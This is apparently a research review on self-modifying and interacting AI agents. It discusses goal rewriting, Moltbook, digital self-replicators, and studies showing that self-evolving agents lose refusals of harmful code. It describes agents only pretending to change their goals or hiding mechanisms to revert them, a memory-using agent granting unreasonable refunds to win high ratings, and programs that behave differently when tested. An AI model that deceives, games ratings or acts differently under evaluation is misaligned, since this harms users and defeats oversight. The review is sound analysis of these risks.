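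If the forecaster visibly changes its own utility function to subtract 3 points for slanting, then slanting against an honest supplier is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to it, and honesty is worth 3. Against a supplier that slants, slanting is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and honesty 0. The forecaster will therefore be honest. The supplier's program can detect this and is honest too, so the retailer earns 3. Judged by the forecaster's present goal, the rewrite is worth 3 points and keeping the goal is worth 1. A realistic agent would choose the rewrite because it judges changes by its present goal, which is also why it normally keeps that goal.

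The rewrite can be worthwhile even if the supplier sometimes misses it. If the supplier notices the change with probability *q* and otherwise slants, the rewrite yields 3*q* on average, which is more than 1 when *q* is above one third.

This example is an inference from the theorem and the payoffs, and Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. The general exception is well known, though. Omohundro himself noted that an agent might add a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and reveal the change, so that opponents believe its threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, expect such changes mainly when the change serves the agent's old goal, the agent cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal.

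In many cases, changing the decision rule would be enough. The forecaster could keep its goal and install a rule like DupocBot's, which cooperates if it can prove that the other side will. This works only if the supplier's program checks what the forecaster will do, not just what its goal is, and if the forecaster cannot drop the rule later. If the forecaster could decide afresh at the moment of the exchange, its unchanged goal would favour slanting, because the supplier would already have committed to honesty.

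A series of visible rewrites can also leave an agent with a goal it would never have accepted at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine one agent that values only paperclips and another that values only thumbtacks. To form an alliance, both adopt a goal that gives half its weight to each product. A third agent, whose goal rewards thumbtacks and penalises paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, and giving in would leave no paperclips and 30 thumbtacks, then war is worth 10 and giving in is worth 15 under the shared goal, so both agents give in. The agent that originally valued only paperclips has now chosen, in two steps, a goal that penalises them.

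The agent could have prevented this by adding a clause that forbids any later change that would set back its original goal. But the clause would make it a less attractive ally, because its old goal would still influence what it does next. The agent would serve its old goal even better by only pretending to change, or by hiding a mechanism that later switched the goal back. Other agents would have reason to look for such tricks, so they would trust a rewrite only if it were hard to fake.

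### Small errors of judgement

Another assumption is that the system reasons perfectly, which no real system does. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall slightly short of perfect reasoning and found that the kind of shortfall makes a large difference.

Suppose an agent sometimes picks an option whose total value is up to ε below the best one. If it can also modify itself, the value it loses from step *t* onwards can be as large as

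min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ))

The worst-case loss grows exponentially because of discounting. If a flaw takes effect only at step *t*, the agent today gives the resulting loss only γ<sup>*t*−1</sup> of its full weight. An agent that overlooks a loss of ε today may therefore accept a rewrite that leads to a loss of ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup> at step *t*. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step, 0.10 at step 23 and 1.03 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches the maximum possible loss of 10.

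Errors in what the agent knows do not build up in this way. If an agent always picks the best option by a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. It never accepts a rewrite that looks worse by that utility function, so the function stays the same. Slightly wrong beliefs about the world also cause only a bounded loss, though the bound is different.

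These are worst cases for an agent that can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. But self-rewriting systems that choose edits by noisy test scores sometimes pick the worse option, which is the more dangerous kind of imperfection.

### What happens to safeguards in practice

Even where goal preservation works, it protects only what the utility function contains. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as writing malicious software. But the score that guides an agent's self-modification usually measures only completed tasks, so an edit that raises the score counts as an improvement even if it weakens the refusals.

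Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether safeguards weaken as agents improve themselves. They looked for "misevolution", or self-modification that goes wrong in unintended ways, along four routes: memory, workflow (the order of steps and how an agent combines their results), training and tools. For two of these routes, they measured how agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after self-modification.

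| Route | Agent | Requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, after three rounds | 99.4%, 54.4% | 0.6%, 20.6% |
| Workflow | Coding system on Qwen2.5-72B, after 20 rounds | 36.3%, 5.6% | 54.4%, 83.1% |

The first agent spent its three rounds fixing faults in ordinary software and writing down strategies that had worked, and its weights never changed. Shao and colleagues compared it with the same agent without any memory, so part of the drop in refusals may come from the longer prompt rather than anything the agent learned. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references brought refusals back up to 66.9%, which suggests that how it used them also mattered.

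The workflow case is a clearer example of a harmless-looking change. The system searched for a sequence of steps that did well on programming exercises, and settled on writing three separate answers and combining them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous. In one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulated message.

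Training weakened safeguards gradually. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained on problems they set for themselves. All had become less safe, even when the practice material contained nothing openly harmful. A computer-using agent that had trained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

Memory could also cause a sudden change. In a customer service simulation, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds and then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. Someone who inspected the agent at round 50 would have had no warning. Several leading models faced 40 similar test cases across sales, service, medicine and finance. More than 60% of the time, they took actions that had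 scored well in the past but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the memories.

The results on tools differ in having no "before" figure. When agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. When researchers offered them public software with hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.28% of the time. These results show that agents are poor at checking what they add to themselves, but not that adding tools made them worse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check more carefully.

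Undoing a change may not bring the old behaviour back. Tallam gave an agent a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories from users who rewarded speed. A model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style, and the score rose from 2.0 at the start to 7.0 after the change. When Tallam restored the original description but left the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained.

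This was one small test with five tasks, and it had no control group of agents that kept the careful description and met the same users. The memories may have recorded only that users liked speed, which could have happened under either description. Either way, someone who checked only the restored description would have misjudged the agent.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that are capable, narrow in role and self-modifying, but don't exchange messages with other agents.

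### Does safety have to fade in a closed society?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents cannot simultaneously keep evolving, stay completely isolated from people and remain safe.

They represent safety as an ideal distribution π\*, which gives the probability that each possible output ought to have. Nearly all of that probability falls on safe outputs. If *P* is the distribution of outputs that the society trains on in a given round, its distance from the ideal is

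*D* = Σ π\*(*z*) log(π\*(*z*) / *P*(*z*))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *z*. The distance is large when the society rarely produces things that the ideal produces often. The argument then has four steps.

1. An isolated society receives no new information about π\*. By a standard theorem, the information its agents carry about π\* can stay the same or fall, but cannot rise.
2. In each round, the agents train on a sample of *N* of their own outputs. A safe behaviour with probability *p* is missing from the sample with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 outputs, for example, is missing from 37% of samples of 1,000.
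3. If a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing from the sample, training makes that behaviour less likely by at least a fixed fraction on average, apart from a small error term.
4. Rare safe behaviours therefore fade, and *D* grows.

Most of the conclusion depends on the third step, which is an assumption. Training on arithmetic might leave a model's refusals untouched, or even strengthen them. The first step doesn't justify this assumption, because information that cannot increase may still stay constant. The theorem's conclusion is only that rare safe behaviours face "systematic decay pressure", and the result that follows from it describes a typical outcome. Both are weaker claims than the abstract's "impossible" or the full title's "always".

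The definitions also have problems. *D* grows even when agents lose variety without becoming less safe. If they went from a hundred polite ways of refusing a request to one, they would count as having drifted from human values. Wang and colleagues' definition of isolation also allows a fixed safety checker that people install at the start and no agent can change. The society would receive nothing from outside, but the checker would keep its original information about π\*. It might work poorly in new situations, which is a different problem from forgetting.

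The experiments used two small systems built on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. In the first, one agent set questions, another learned to answer them, and both adjusted their weights. In the second, agents talked to each other and saved summaries in memory. Over 20 rounds, both systems became less truthful and easier to trick into giving harmful answers. The average harmfulness of the first system's answers to an attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

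The decline is evidence that self-training can erode safeguards, which fits what Shao and colleagues found, but it is much weaker evidence for the theory. Neither system learned by the rule in the proof, which has agents imitate samples of their own outputs. Both systems were isolated, so the experiment cannot show that isolation caused the decline. The starting score of 3.6 out of 5 also means the attack already worked quite well before any self-modification.

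### What happened on Moltbook

Wang and colleagues also give examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026. Some agents there invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced that they had joined. One agent proposed replacing English with a compact language of 256 symbols, and others suggested improvements. Another replied to a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same compliment about "insightful architecture" several times. Wang and colleagues interpret these as examples of a closed society losing touch with reality.

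Moltbook was never closed, though. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents joined. Most ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working continuously on its owner's computer. OpenClaw agents learn new skills by reading text files, and the Moltbook file had them return every half hour, download a list of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. A person had to verify each agent, and the platform's operators could change the instructions at any time. The agents did modify themselves in a shallow sense, since installing the skill added a line to their list of recurring tasks.

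Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for signs that agents were passing each other risky instructions. They searched 39,026 posts for words and phrases such as "run", "use", "should" and "how to", and found that 7,173 (18.4%) contained language that might prompt another agent to act. Because the search detected only instruction-like wording, most of these posts could be harmless. Replies that warned against something were more common under these posts than under others, but most replies were neutral, and agreement was more common than warning overall.

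Manik and Wang see this as an early form of social regulation. They may be right, but they sorted the replies by keywords, and words like "unsafe" and "risky" may simply come up more often in discussions of how to do things. They also had no information on whether any agent carried out an instruction.

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a much larger dataset of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from January 27 to March 9, 2026, and found little that resembled a society.

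| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Post authors who never commented in their own thread | 91.4% |
| Threads in which no comment received a reply | 85.6% |
| Pairs of agents whose interaction went both ways | 3.3% |
| Comments with no argumentative connection to what they answered | 64.6% |
| Comments that disagreed with what they answered | 0.01% |

On human platforms, about 30–60% of interactions go both ways. When a Moltbook post received any comment, the first usually arrived within a minute. The last two rows depend on a classifier trained on human debates, which may miss some disagreements between agents, but the figure is so low that agents are unlikely to have been keeping each other in check. These findings also suggest a more mundane explanation for the repeated compliment, which looks like the output of a program that comments on a schedule.

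Editing the instruction file did change the agents' behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old copies of Moltbook's files from a web archive and compared activity before and after each edit. Daily posts fell by 48% after a complete rewrite of the half-hourly checklist around March 1. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until the operators made it an explicit step in the checklist. New limits on first-day activity in February cut the average new agent's actions from 33 to 4, although a server can enforce such limits regardless of what the agents read.

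Other edits worked less well. After a ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main forum, the number of these posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But overall activity was also falling, and their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. That share rose to 53.1% after another set of changes on February 25. Several of these edits came close together or changed more than one thing, so their effects are hard to separate.

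### How changes spread through messages

A message that changes an agent with lasting memory could, in principle, also include an instruction to pass the message on. Suppose each agent that stores such an instruction sends it to 20 others, and a share *s* of them store it too. Each agent that stores it then leads to an average of 20*s* more doing so, which is a loop gain with the same threshold of 1. If *s* is 4%, the gain is 0.8, and an instruction that starts with one agent reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, counting the first, before it dies out. If *s* is 6%, the gain is 1.2, and the instruction can keep spreading through the network.

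Nobody has measured *s* on Moltbook. The flat threads and unrelated comments suggest that agents there took little notice of each other, which would keep *s* low. It may be higher among agents that share a task. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, many of the agents that shared a message board later joined the same attack.

The changes that clearly spread on Moltbook came from a central instruction file. A single edit to it could reach every active agent within half an hour, and the agents had no way to judge whether the new version still served their owners. A firm whose agents all load the same instruction file faces a similar risk. If the retailer's code optimiser can edit that file, it can change how the other two systems behave at the same time, without editing their code.

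## What emerges when simple programs rewrite each other without a set goal?

Messages and code can both spread if they cause agents to pass them on, even if they are no use to those agents. Artificial life researchers have studied this since the 1980s by filling a computer's memory with very short programs that can run, copy or overwrite one another.

### Core War and Tierra

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, two programs share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns running one instruction each. A program loses when it reaches a cell it can't run. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so either program can write to any cell, including those that hold its opponent's code.

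The simplest program, Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell, where it runs again. Dwarf is a four-cell program that writes a zero, which can't run, into every fifth cell. If Imp reaches Dwarf before a zero hits it, Imp usually writes over Dwarf's code. When Dwarf jumps back to the start of its loop, it runs Imp's instruction instead of its own. The memory then contains two Imps, and the game is a draw.

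*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a system whose programs have no contest to win, unlike the programs people write for Core War. Ray wrote one 80-instruction program that only copied itself, put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, and let random errors alter the copies. When the memory was 80% full, the system began removing programs, starting with old ones and those that caused errors. Programs could read and run each other's code but could not write over it.

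Parasites, which copy themselves by running a neighbour's code, typically appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case, a single altered bit turned the label on a program's copying routine into the label that marks the program's end. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. The offspring searched the memory for the routine, found a neighbour's and ran it.

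| Type | Instructions | How it copied itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own routine |
| Parasite | 45 | By running a neighbour's routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own routine, and through any parasite that ran it, which then made copies of the hyper-parasite |
| Social program | 61 | Only beside similar programs, by running partly through their code |
| Cheater | 27 | By sitting between two social programs and intercepting that step |

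More sizes of program survived when a parasite was present. When Ray started 20 sizes together without mutation, 8 remained after 30 million instructions. With a parasite present, 16 remained, including the parasite.

Tierra's write protection stopped programs from editing each other, but one program could still exploit another by reading and running its code. This limitation matters for systems like the retailer's.

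### Copying that nobody wrote

Ray supplied the first self-copying program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one would appear from random bytes. They used BFF, a tiny language in which 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The instructions move pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte, or form a loop. Zero is used to end loops, and all other values do nothing.

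The experiment starts with 131,072 random 64-byte programs, which the researchers call a soup. In each round, or epoch, the software does the following:

1. It pairs the programs at random.
2. It joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the string from the first byte, for at most 8,192 steps. The code and the data are the same bytes, so the string can overwrite either half of itself as it runs.
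4. It cuts the string in the middle and returns both halves to the soup.

The software also changes a few bytes at random. It never scores, copies or removes a program, so a program spreads only if it writes its own bytes over its partner's when run.

To detect a takeover, the researchers measured

*H* = (entropy per byte) − (compressed size per byte)

both in bits. Entropy here depends only on how often each byte value occurs. In a random soup both terms are about 8, so *H* is near 0. If one program fills the soup, the compressed size falls almost to nothing and *H* can approach 6.

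Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, usually abruptly. In one run traced byte by byte, the first lasting copier appeared at epoch 2,355. Zeros then spread through the population of programs and set the copiers back, but a related family of copiers later took over.

A simple model explains why takeovers are sudden. Suppose a copier always overwrites its partner when it comes first in the pair, and is destroyed with probability *d* when it comes second. The number of copiers then grows on average by a factor of

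½ × 2 + ½ × (1 − *d*) = 1.5 − *d*/2

per epoch. This is a loop gain, and it is above 1 unless *d* is 1. If *d* is 0, one copier can fill half the soup in roughly 30 epochs. The model also implies that the descendants of a single copier die out with probability *d*, so many copiers may vanish before one spreads.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then checked whether mutation or a lucky starting soup could explain the result.

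| Experiment | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| The same without mutation | About 40% |
| The same without mutation, and with a fixed pattern of pairings | About 50% |
| Random start, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one handwritten copier, 128 epochs | 22% |

Mutation was clearly unnecessary for copiers to form. Copiers were rarely present at the start, since one that was would often have taken over within 128 epochs, as the handwritten one did. Most must have formed later, while programs were overwriting themselves and each other.

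The researchers concluded that self-modification was the main cause of self-copying, but later work by some of the same team weakens that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested for copiers directly by running a program with random partners for five generations and checking whether most of its bytes persisted. This let them distinguish a copier's first appearance from its takeover.

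| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Pairing and running programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 also favoured | 94,000 |

Pairing produced copiers about six times faster than blind guessing, but guessing with a better mix of bytes was 10 to 50 times faster than pairing. People chose that mix knowing which bytes do something, so the comparison slightly favors guessing. Still, interaction does not seem to be an especially effective way to create copiers. It does spread them, which random guessing can't do. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that assembled longer strings from pieces copied earlier, copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

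Whether copiers emerge also depends heavily on the language. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no copiers after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ copier they could write took 60 bytes, and a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier also produced none. When they put a handwritten copier into either SUBLEQ soup, copiers often took over quickly.

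The chance of guessing 25 particular bytes is about 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>. The measured chance that a random BFF program is a copier is 1 in 29 million, close to the chance of guessing three particular bytes. These figures are only a rough guide because many different programs can do the same job, and the researchers expect that factors other than length also matter.

These soups meet only two of the four conditions, communication and self-modification. They still provide a minimal example of an emergent goal, which is to be copied.

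### When the programs also have a task

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task. Each program was 32 random bytes of machine code for a simulation of a real processor, the Z80. The researchers divided 524,288 programs among 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic or cubic.

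Before each possible interaction, the software tested a program on three input numbers. If all three answers were right, the program interacted with probability

*p* = 1 − *Ck*/512

where *k* is the average number of steps it used and *C* sets the penalty for slowness. If any answer was wrong, *p* was 0.3. Passing the test did not copy the program. It only gave the program more chances to run with a partner, and the program still needed its own code for copying.

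Over a million epochs, the abilities to copy and to calculate appeared in the same programs, but copying initially interfered with the task. The first successful copiers were long chains of instructions that moved two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could calculate, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They needed only a few bytes, which left room for the calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose.

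The compact copiers also survived mutation better, so they eventually took over even without tasks, though more slowly. With the block-copy instruction and its close relatives removed, a longer copying loop took over. Without tasks, that takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

Having to copy themselves made the programs worse at the task. When the software copied them instead, the population solved more of the harder polynomials. Selection for copying can therefore lower performance on an assigned task, at least for a time, even when good performance brings an advantage.

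The penalty for slowness led many programs to stop as soon as they had the answer. Less expectedly, in a minority of runs, some programs also came to run fewer steps when the software was timing them. They used one of the processor's storage slots to decide whether to stop early. That slot always held zero during interactions, but during testing it held the input number, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16.

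The programs still computed the polynomial correctly, so they were not cheating at the task. But a 32-byte program, which could not intend anything, had acquired a way to distinguish a test from ordinary operation. A capable system that behaves differently under test may likewise do so without any plan to mislead its testers. In both cases, the practical problem is that the test no longer measures ordinary behaviour.

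### A language model that writes Core War programs

Random changes to bytes rarely produce a long program that works. The system in *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, to write and change programs for Core War. It starts with one program and then repeats a round of four steps.

1. The language model writes new programs or modifies earlier ones.
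2. Each new program fights the champions of previous rounds, all in the same memory.
3. The software groups programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group. Like the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, this preserves unusual versions that may prove useful later.
4. The highest scorer becomes the new champion and joins the list of opponents.

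In a battle between *N* programs lasting *T* steps, each step is worth *N*/*T* points, split equally among the programs still running. If one of two programs stops halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. Digital Red Queen therefore has a set goal, unlike the soups, but the goal gets harder as the list of opponents grows.

The first experiment was a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written programs. Without evolution, a program from the language model beat 1.7% of them on average. After 1,000 attempts against each opponent, the evolved specialists together beat 89.1% of the human-written programs, or 96.3% including ties. But the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of all 294, so most had evolved to beat one particular opponent.

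Repeated rounds produced more general programs. Across 96 separate runs, champions from later rounds could, on average, beat or tie a larger share of 317 human-written programs. One of the stronger programs beat 80.1% of them and beat or tied 84.5%. Rock-paper-scissors patterns, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were 77% less common when each new program faced the last ten champions than when it faced only the latest.

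Evolving programs against a growing list of opponents has helped in another game too. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, had language models rewrite programs of 500 to 1,700 lines that control teams of three in capture the flag. Programs that evolved against past champions won 61.7% of games against unfamiliar opponents, while programs from two methods with fixed opponents won 34.2% and 31.2%. The programs that won 34.2% had won 78.0% against the opponents they evolved against. Li and colleagues' method also used more testing and gave extra weight to difficult opponents, so the growing list probably accounts for only part of the difference.

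Newer models also do well at Core War. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) reran Digital Red Queen with four of them. When each model worked alone, its champion programs beat or tied 65% to 78% of a set of human-written programs.

### Similar behaviour from different code

The separate runs of Digital Red Queen started from different programs but grew more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues described each champion by its scores against the 317 human-written programs, and these scores varied less from run to run over the rounds. The code itself stayed as varied as before, judging by another model's numerical summaries of it. The researchers compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

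The effect was weak and showed up only across many runs. Some of it may simply result from the programs getting better. Two programs that each beat 30% of the same opponents can have different results against up to 60% of them, but two that each beat 85% can differ on at most 30%. All the runs also used the same language model and scoring rule.

If the pattern holds more widely, comparing code would be a poor way to predict whether two systems will act alike. Two retailers' pricing systems could come to respond to competitors in the same way even if they shared no code.

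Competition alone doesn't guarantee that agents adapt well. In *CodeClash* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues had language-model agents compete in six games, including Core War, and rewrite their own programs between rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked first, won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Some of that drop is expected, since agents lose more often to strong opponents. But the agents also often misread why they had lost and changed code without testing it.

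In Core War, letting the agents read their opponent's previous program made little difference. Claude read it in 99.3% of rounds and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points, while GPT-5 read it in 12.8% and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. These models are about a year old, and current ones may adapt better. Digital Red Queen tested many candidates and kept the few that won, so it did not depend on a model understanding why it lost.

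### From tiny programs to capable systems

The soups rely on an enormous number of trials that each take little compute. A run of 16,000 epochs includes about a billion interactions, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine produced its best coding agent in 80 rounds. Undirected changes would almost never create a copier in so few attempts. Most software also breaks easily. Ray expected almost any random change to ordinary machine code to break it, so he designed Tierra's language to tolerate such changes better. Copiers have since appeared in Z80 code, but in a simulator that redirected every out-of-range memory address to a valid one, which prevented many crashes.

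The rarity of self-copying programs offers much less protection once a language model writes the code. A capable model can write such a program on the first attempt, and programs it modifies usually still run. Knierim and colleagues usefully separate invention from spread. Invention is easy for capable systems, so the outcome depends mainly on whether copies end up somewhere they will run and whether anything removes them.

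Every byte in a soup is writable and any program may run, but at the retailer only the code optimiser can edit other programs, so code could spread widely only through its edits. Suppose the optimiser uses existing programs as models for new ones, and one of them contains a block of code with a comment instructing programmers to include it in every new program. The optimiser copies both, even though the block saves no money. If each program with the block serves as a model for 1.5 new ones on average, reviewers must remove the block from more than a third of those new programs to stop it from spreading.

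The firm's cost score would help only if the block changed it noticeably. A stricter test would help more, because the retailer can refuse to run a program that fails, whereas Cicala and colleagues let failing programs interact 30% of the time. But if the test checked only whether each program did its job, a program that did it well would pass even if it carried the block.

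## Do systems that share their improvements advance faster than systems working alone?

Useful code can also spread between systems, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine it passes only from parent to child. If one branch of the archive develops a better search tool and another develops a better way of running tests, no agent gets both unless one branch independently develops the other's improvement, so many discoveries never reach the best agent.

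### Agents that learn from each other's edits

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) removed that barrier by evolving agents in groups, which were pairs in its experiments. Each round otherwise works much like a round of the Darwin Gödel Machine. First, each of the two parents adds to a shared pool the edits in its own history, its attempt at a randomly chosen task that it failed, the full log of that attempt, and the test result. A separate model then reads the whole pool, not just one agent's log, and proposes changes to each parent's tools or workflow. The parents make those changes to their own code, which produces two children.

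The agents exchange records instead of conversing. One parent can see how its partner's code changed and how the partner performed afterward, and can write its own version of the partner's tool.

To choose parents, the software multiplies each agent's success rate by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the tasks it solves differ from those solved by the four agents most like it. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. An agent that solves 40% but has a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so it ranks higher.

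Weng and colleagues compared this with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each agent learned only from its own record. SWE-bench Verified is the subset of SWE-bench tasks that people have confirmed are solvable.

| | Sharing | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Agents created in the SWE-bench run | 60, in 30 rounds | 60, in 60 rounds |
| Estimated cost of that run | About $13,000 | About $13,000 |
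| Best agent on SWE-bench Verified | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Best agent on Polyglot | 88.3% | 68.3% |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best SWE-bench agent | 17 | 9 |
| Average rounds needed to repair a bug that the researchers had planted | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The number of agents and the cost were therefore about equal. Both methods also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 two thirds of the way through the SWE-bench run. The switch probably explains part of the sharing agents' rise from 20.0% to 71.0%, but not their lead.

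However, the two headline scores may come from different sets of tasks. A score of 71.0% is possible on the full 500-task benchmark (355 solved) but not on the 60-task set used in the smaller tests, while 56.7% is possible on the 60 tasks (34 solved) but not on the 500. The third-best agents allow a fairer comparison because both of their scores fit the 60-task set. They scored 63.3% with sharing and 48.3% without, a gap of about the same size. This comparison still covers only one run of each method, and a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points.

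The methods also choose parents by different rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing. A run with the new rule but no sharing would have separated the two effects. Without one, the best evidence that sharing mattered is the history of individual tools. Weng and colleagues identified nine additions that drove the improvement. The best sharing agent had eight of them and the best isolated agent had five. The other four also appeared in the isolated run, but in other branches, so the best agent never inherited them.

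The bug repairs are less impressive than they look because the shared records probably contained a working version of the broken part. The researchers had paired each broken agent with a healthy one from its original group.

Sharing was easy here because both agents did the same job with similar code, so a tool that helped one would usually help the other. The retailer's systems do different jobs and would benefit less from sharing. For example, a better method for reading sales records would be of little use to the price setter.

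### Training a model on its own teamwork

Improvements can also spread through weights that every member of a team shares. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, work as a team and then trained the model on the team's work.

The method alternates between two stages. In the first, the model writes a plan for a research task that sets out each helper's role and instructions, the order in which a lead agent calls the helpers, and what each must return. Copies of the model carry out the plan, then the model compares the result with the best so far and revises the plan. In the second stage, the team works through each of eight tasks 18 times using the best plan for that task, and the model ranks the results. The researchers train the model on records of the highest-ranked runs, 119 in the first cycle.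 They delete the plan from the lead agent's prompt so that the model learns to organise a team without one.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the model's work with the original model's on three tasks outside the training set. They rated the newer model's work better 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The model also became better at judging work, although the researchers had trained it only to solve tasks. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 93%.

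Results on public benchmarks were much less consistent.

| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific data analysis) | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (writing machine-learning papers, scored out of 10) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (complete research projects, share of a checklist) | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (data modelling, where 1 matches the best human result) | 0.473 | 0.482 |
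| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.1% |

The largest improvement, on MLR-Bench, came from finishing more papers. A missing paper scores zero, and the model delivered 50 papers in 60 attempts, up from 31. The average score of the papers it delivered fell from 3.07 to 2.88. The model never called a helper in these runs, so teamwork during the test cannot explain the gain. Scores on the two coding benchmarks did not improve.

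On the researchers' own tasks, the model did start using helpers without a plan, in 87 of 110 runs compared with 1 of 110 before training. Much of this was probably an existing ability that the model had rarely used. After one cycle, the judges preferred its work to the original model's 62.4% of the time, but 53.5% when the researchers told both models to organise a team.

Lee and colleagues also argue that a model learns more from records of teamwork than from records of one agent working alone. A model trained on the 119 team records beat the original model 68.3% of the time. One trained on 290 solo records did so 64.0% of the time, despite processing about 46% more training text. But the team records covered eight tasks and the solo records four, and both models had trained on four of the five tasks in this comparison. On the fifth, the team-trained model won 48.3% of the time, the same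 as a model trained on 78 solo records. The advantage may therefore not extend to unfamiliar work.

### Inheriting devices without talking

In those experiments, agents gained several kinds of information at once. SwarmWorld, a simulation that Pal, Wang and Buehler of MIT described in August 2026, separates talking to other agents from inheriting what they have built. It places 200 language-model agents on a 72-by-54 grid that contains materials such as chitin, minerals and seaweed and undergoes regular droughts, storms and pollution. The agents have no assigned roles. They gather materials, build devices and write the programs that control those devices, all to make the environment more resilient.

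The Vietnamese news site Soha describes four versions of the experiment.

| Version | Agents can talk, teach and trade | Agents can copy others' programs | Agents share a world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes, and they can edit the code on each other's devices | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | No | Yes | Yes |
| No explicit culture | No | No, they see only physical changes such as a new machine | Yes |
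| Isolated search | No | No | No, 100 agents each have their own |

One agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it on a new device to compare the two. Agents could therefore build on each other's technology without exchanging messages.

For the final test, the researchers removed every agent and subjected the remaining devices to a series of disasters. According to Soha, the shared world without explicit culture scored an average of 0.0446 for the services its devices kept running, about 25% higher than the best results from the 100 isolated worlds (0.0356).

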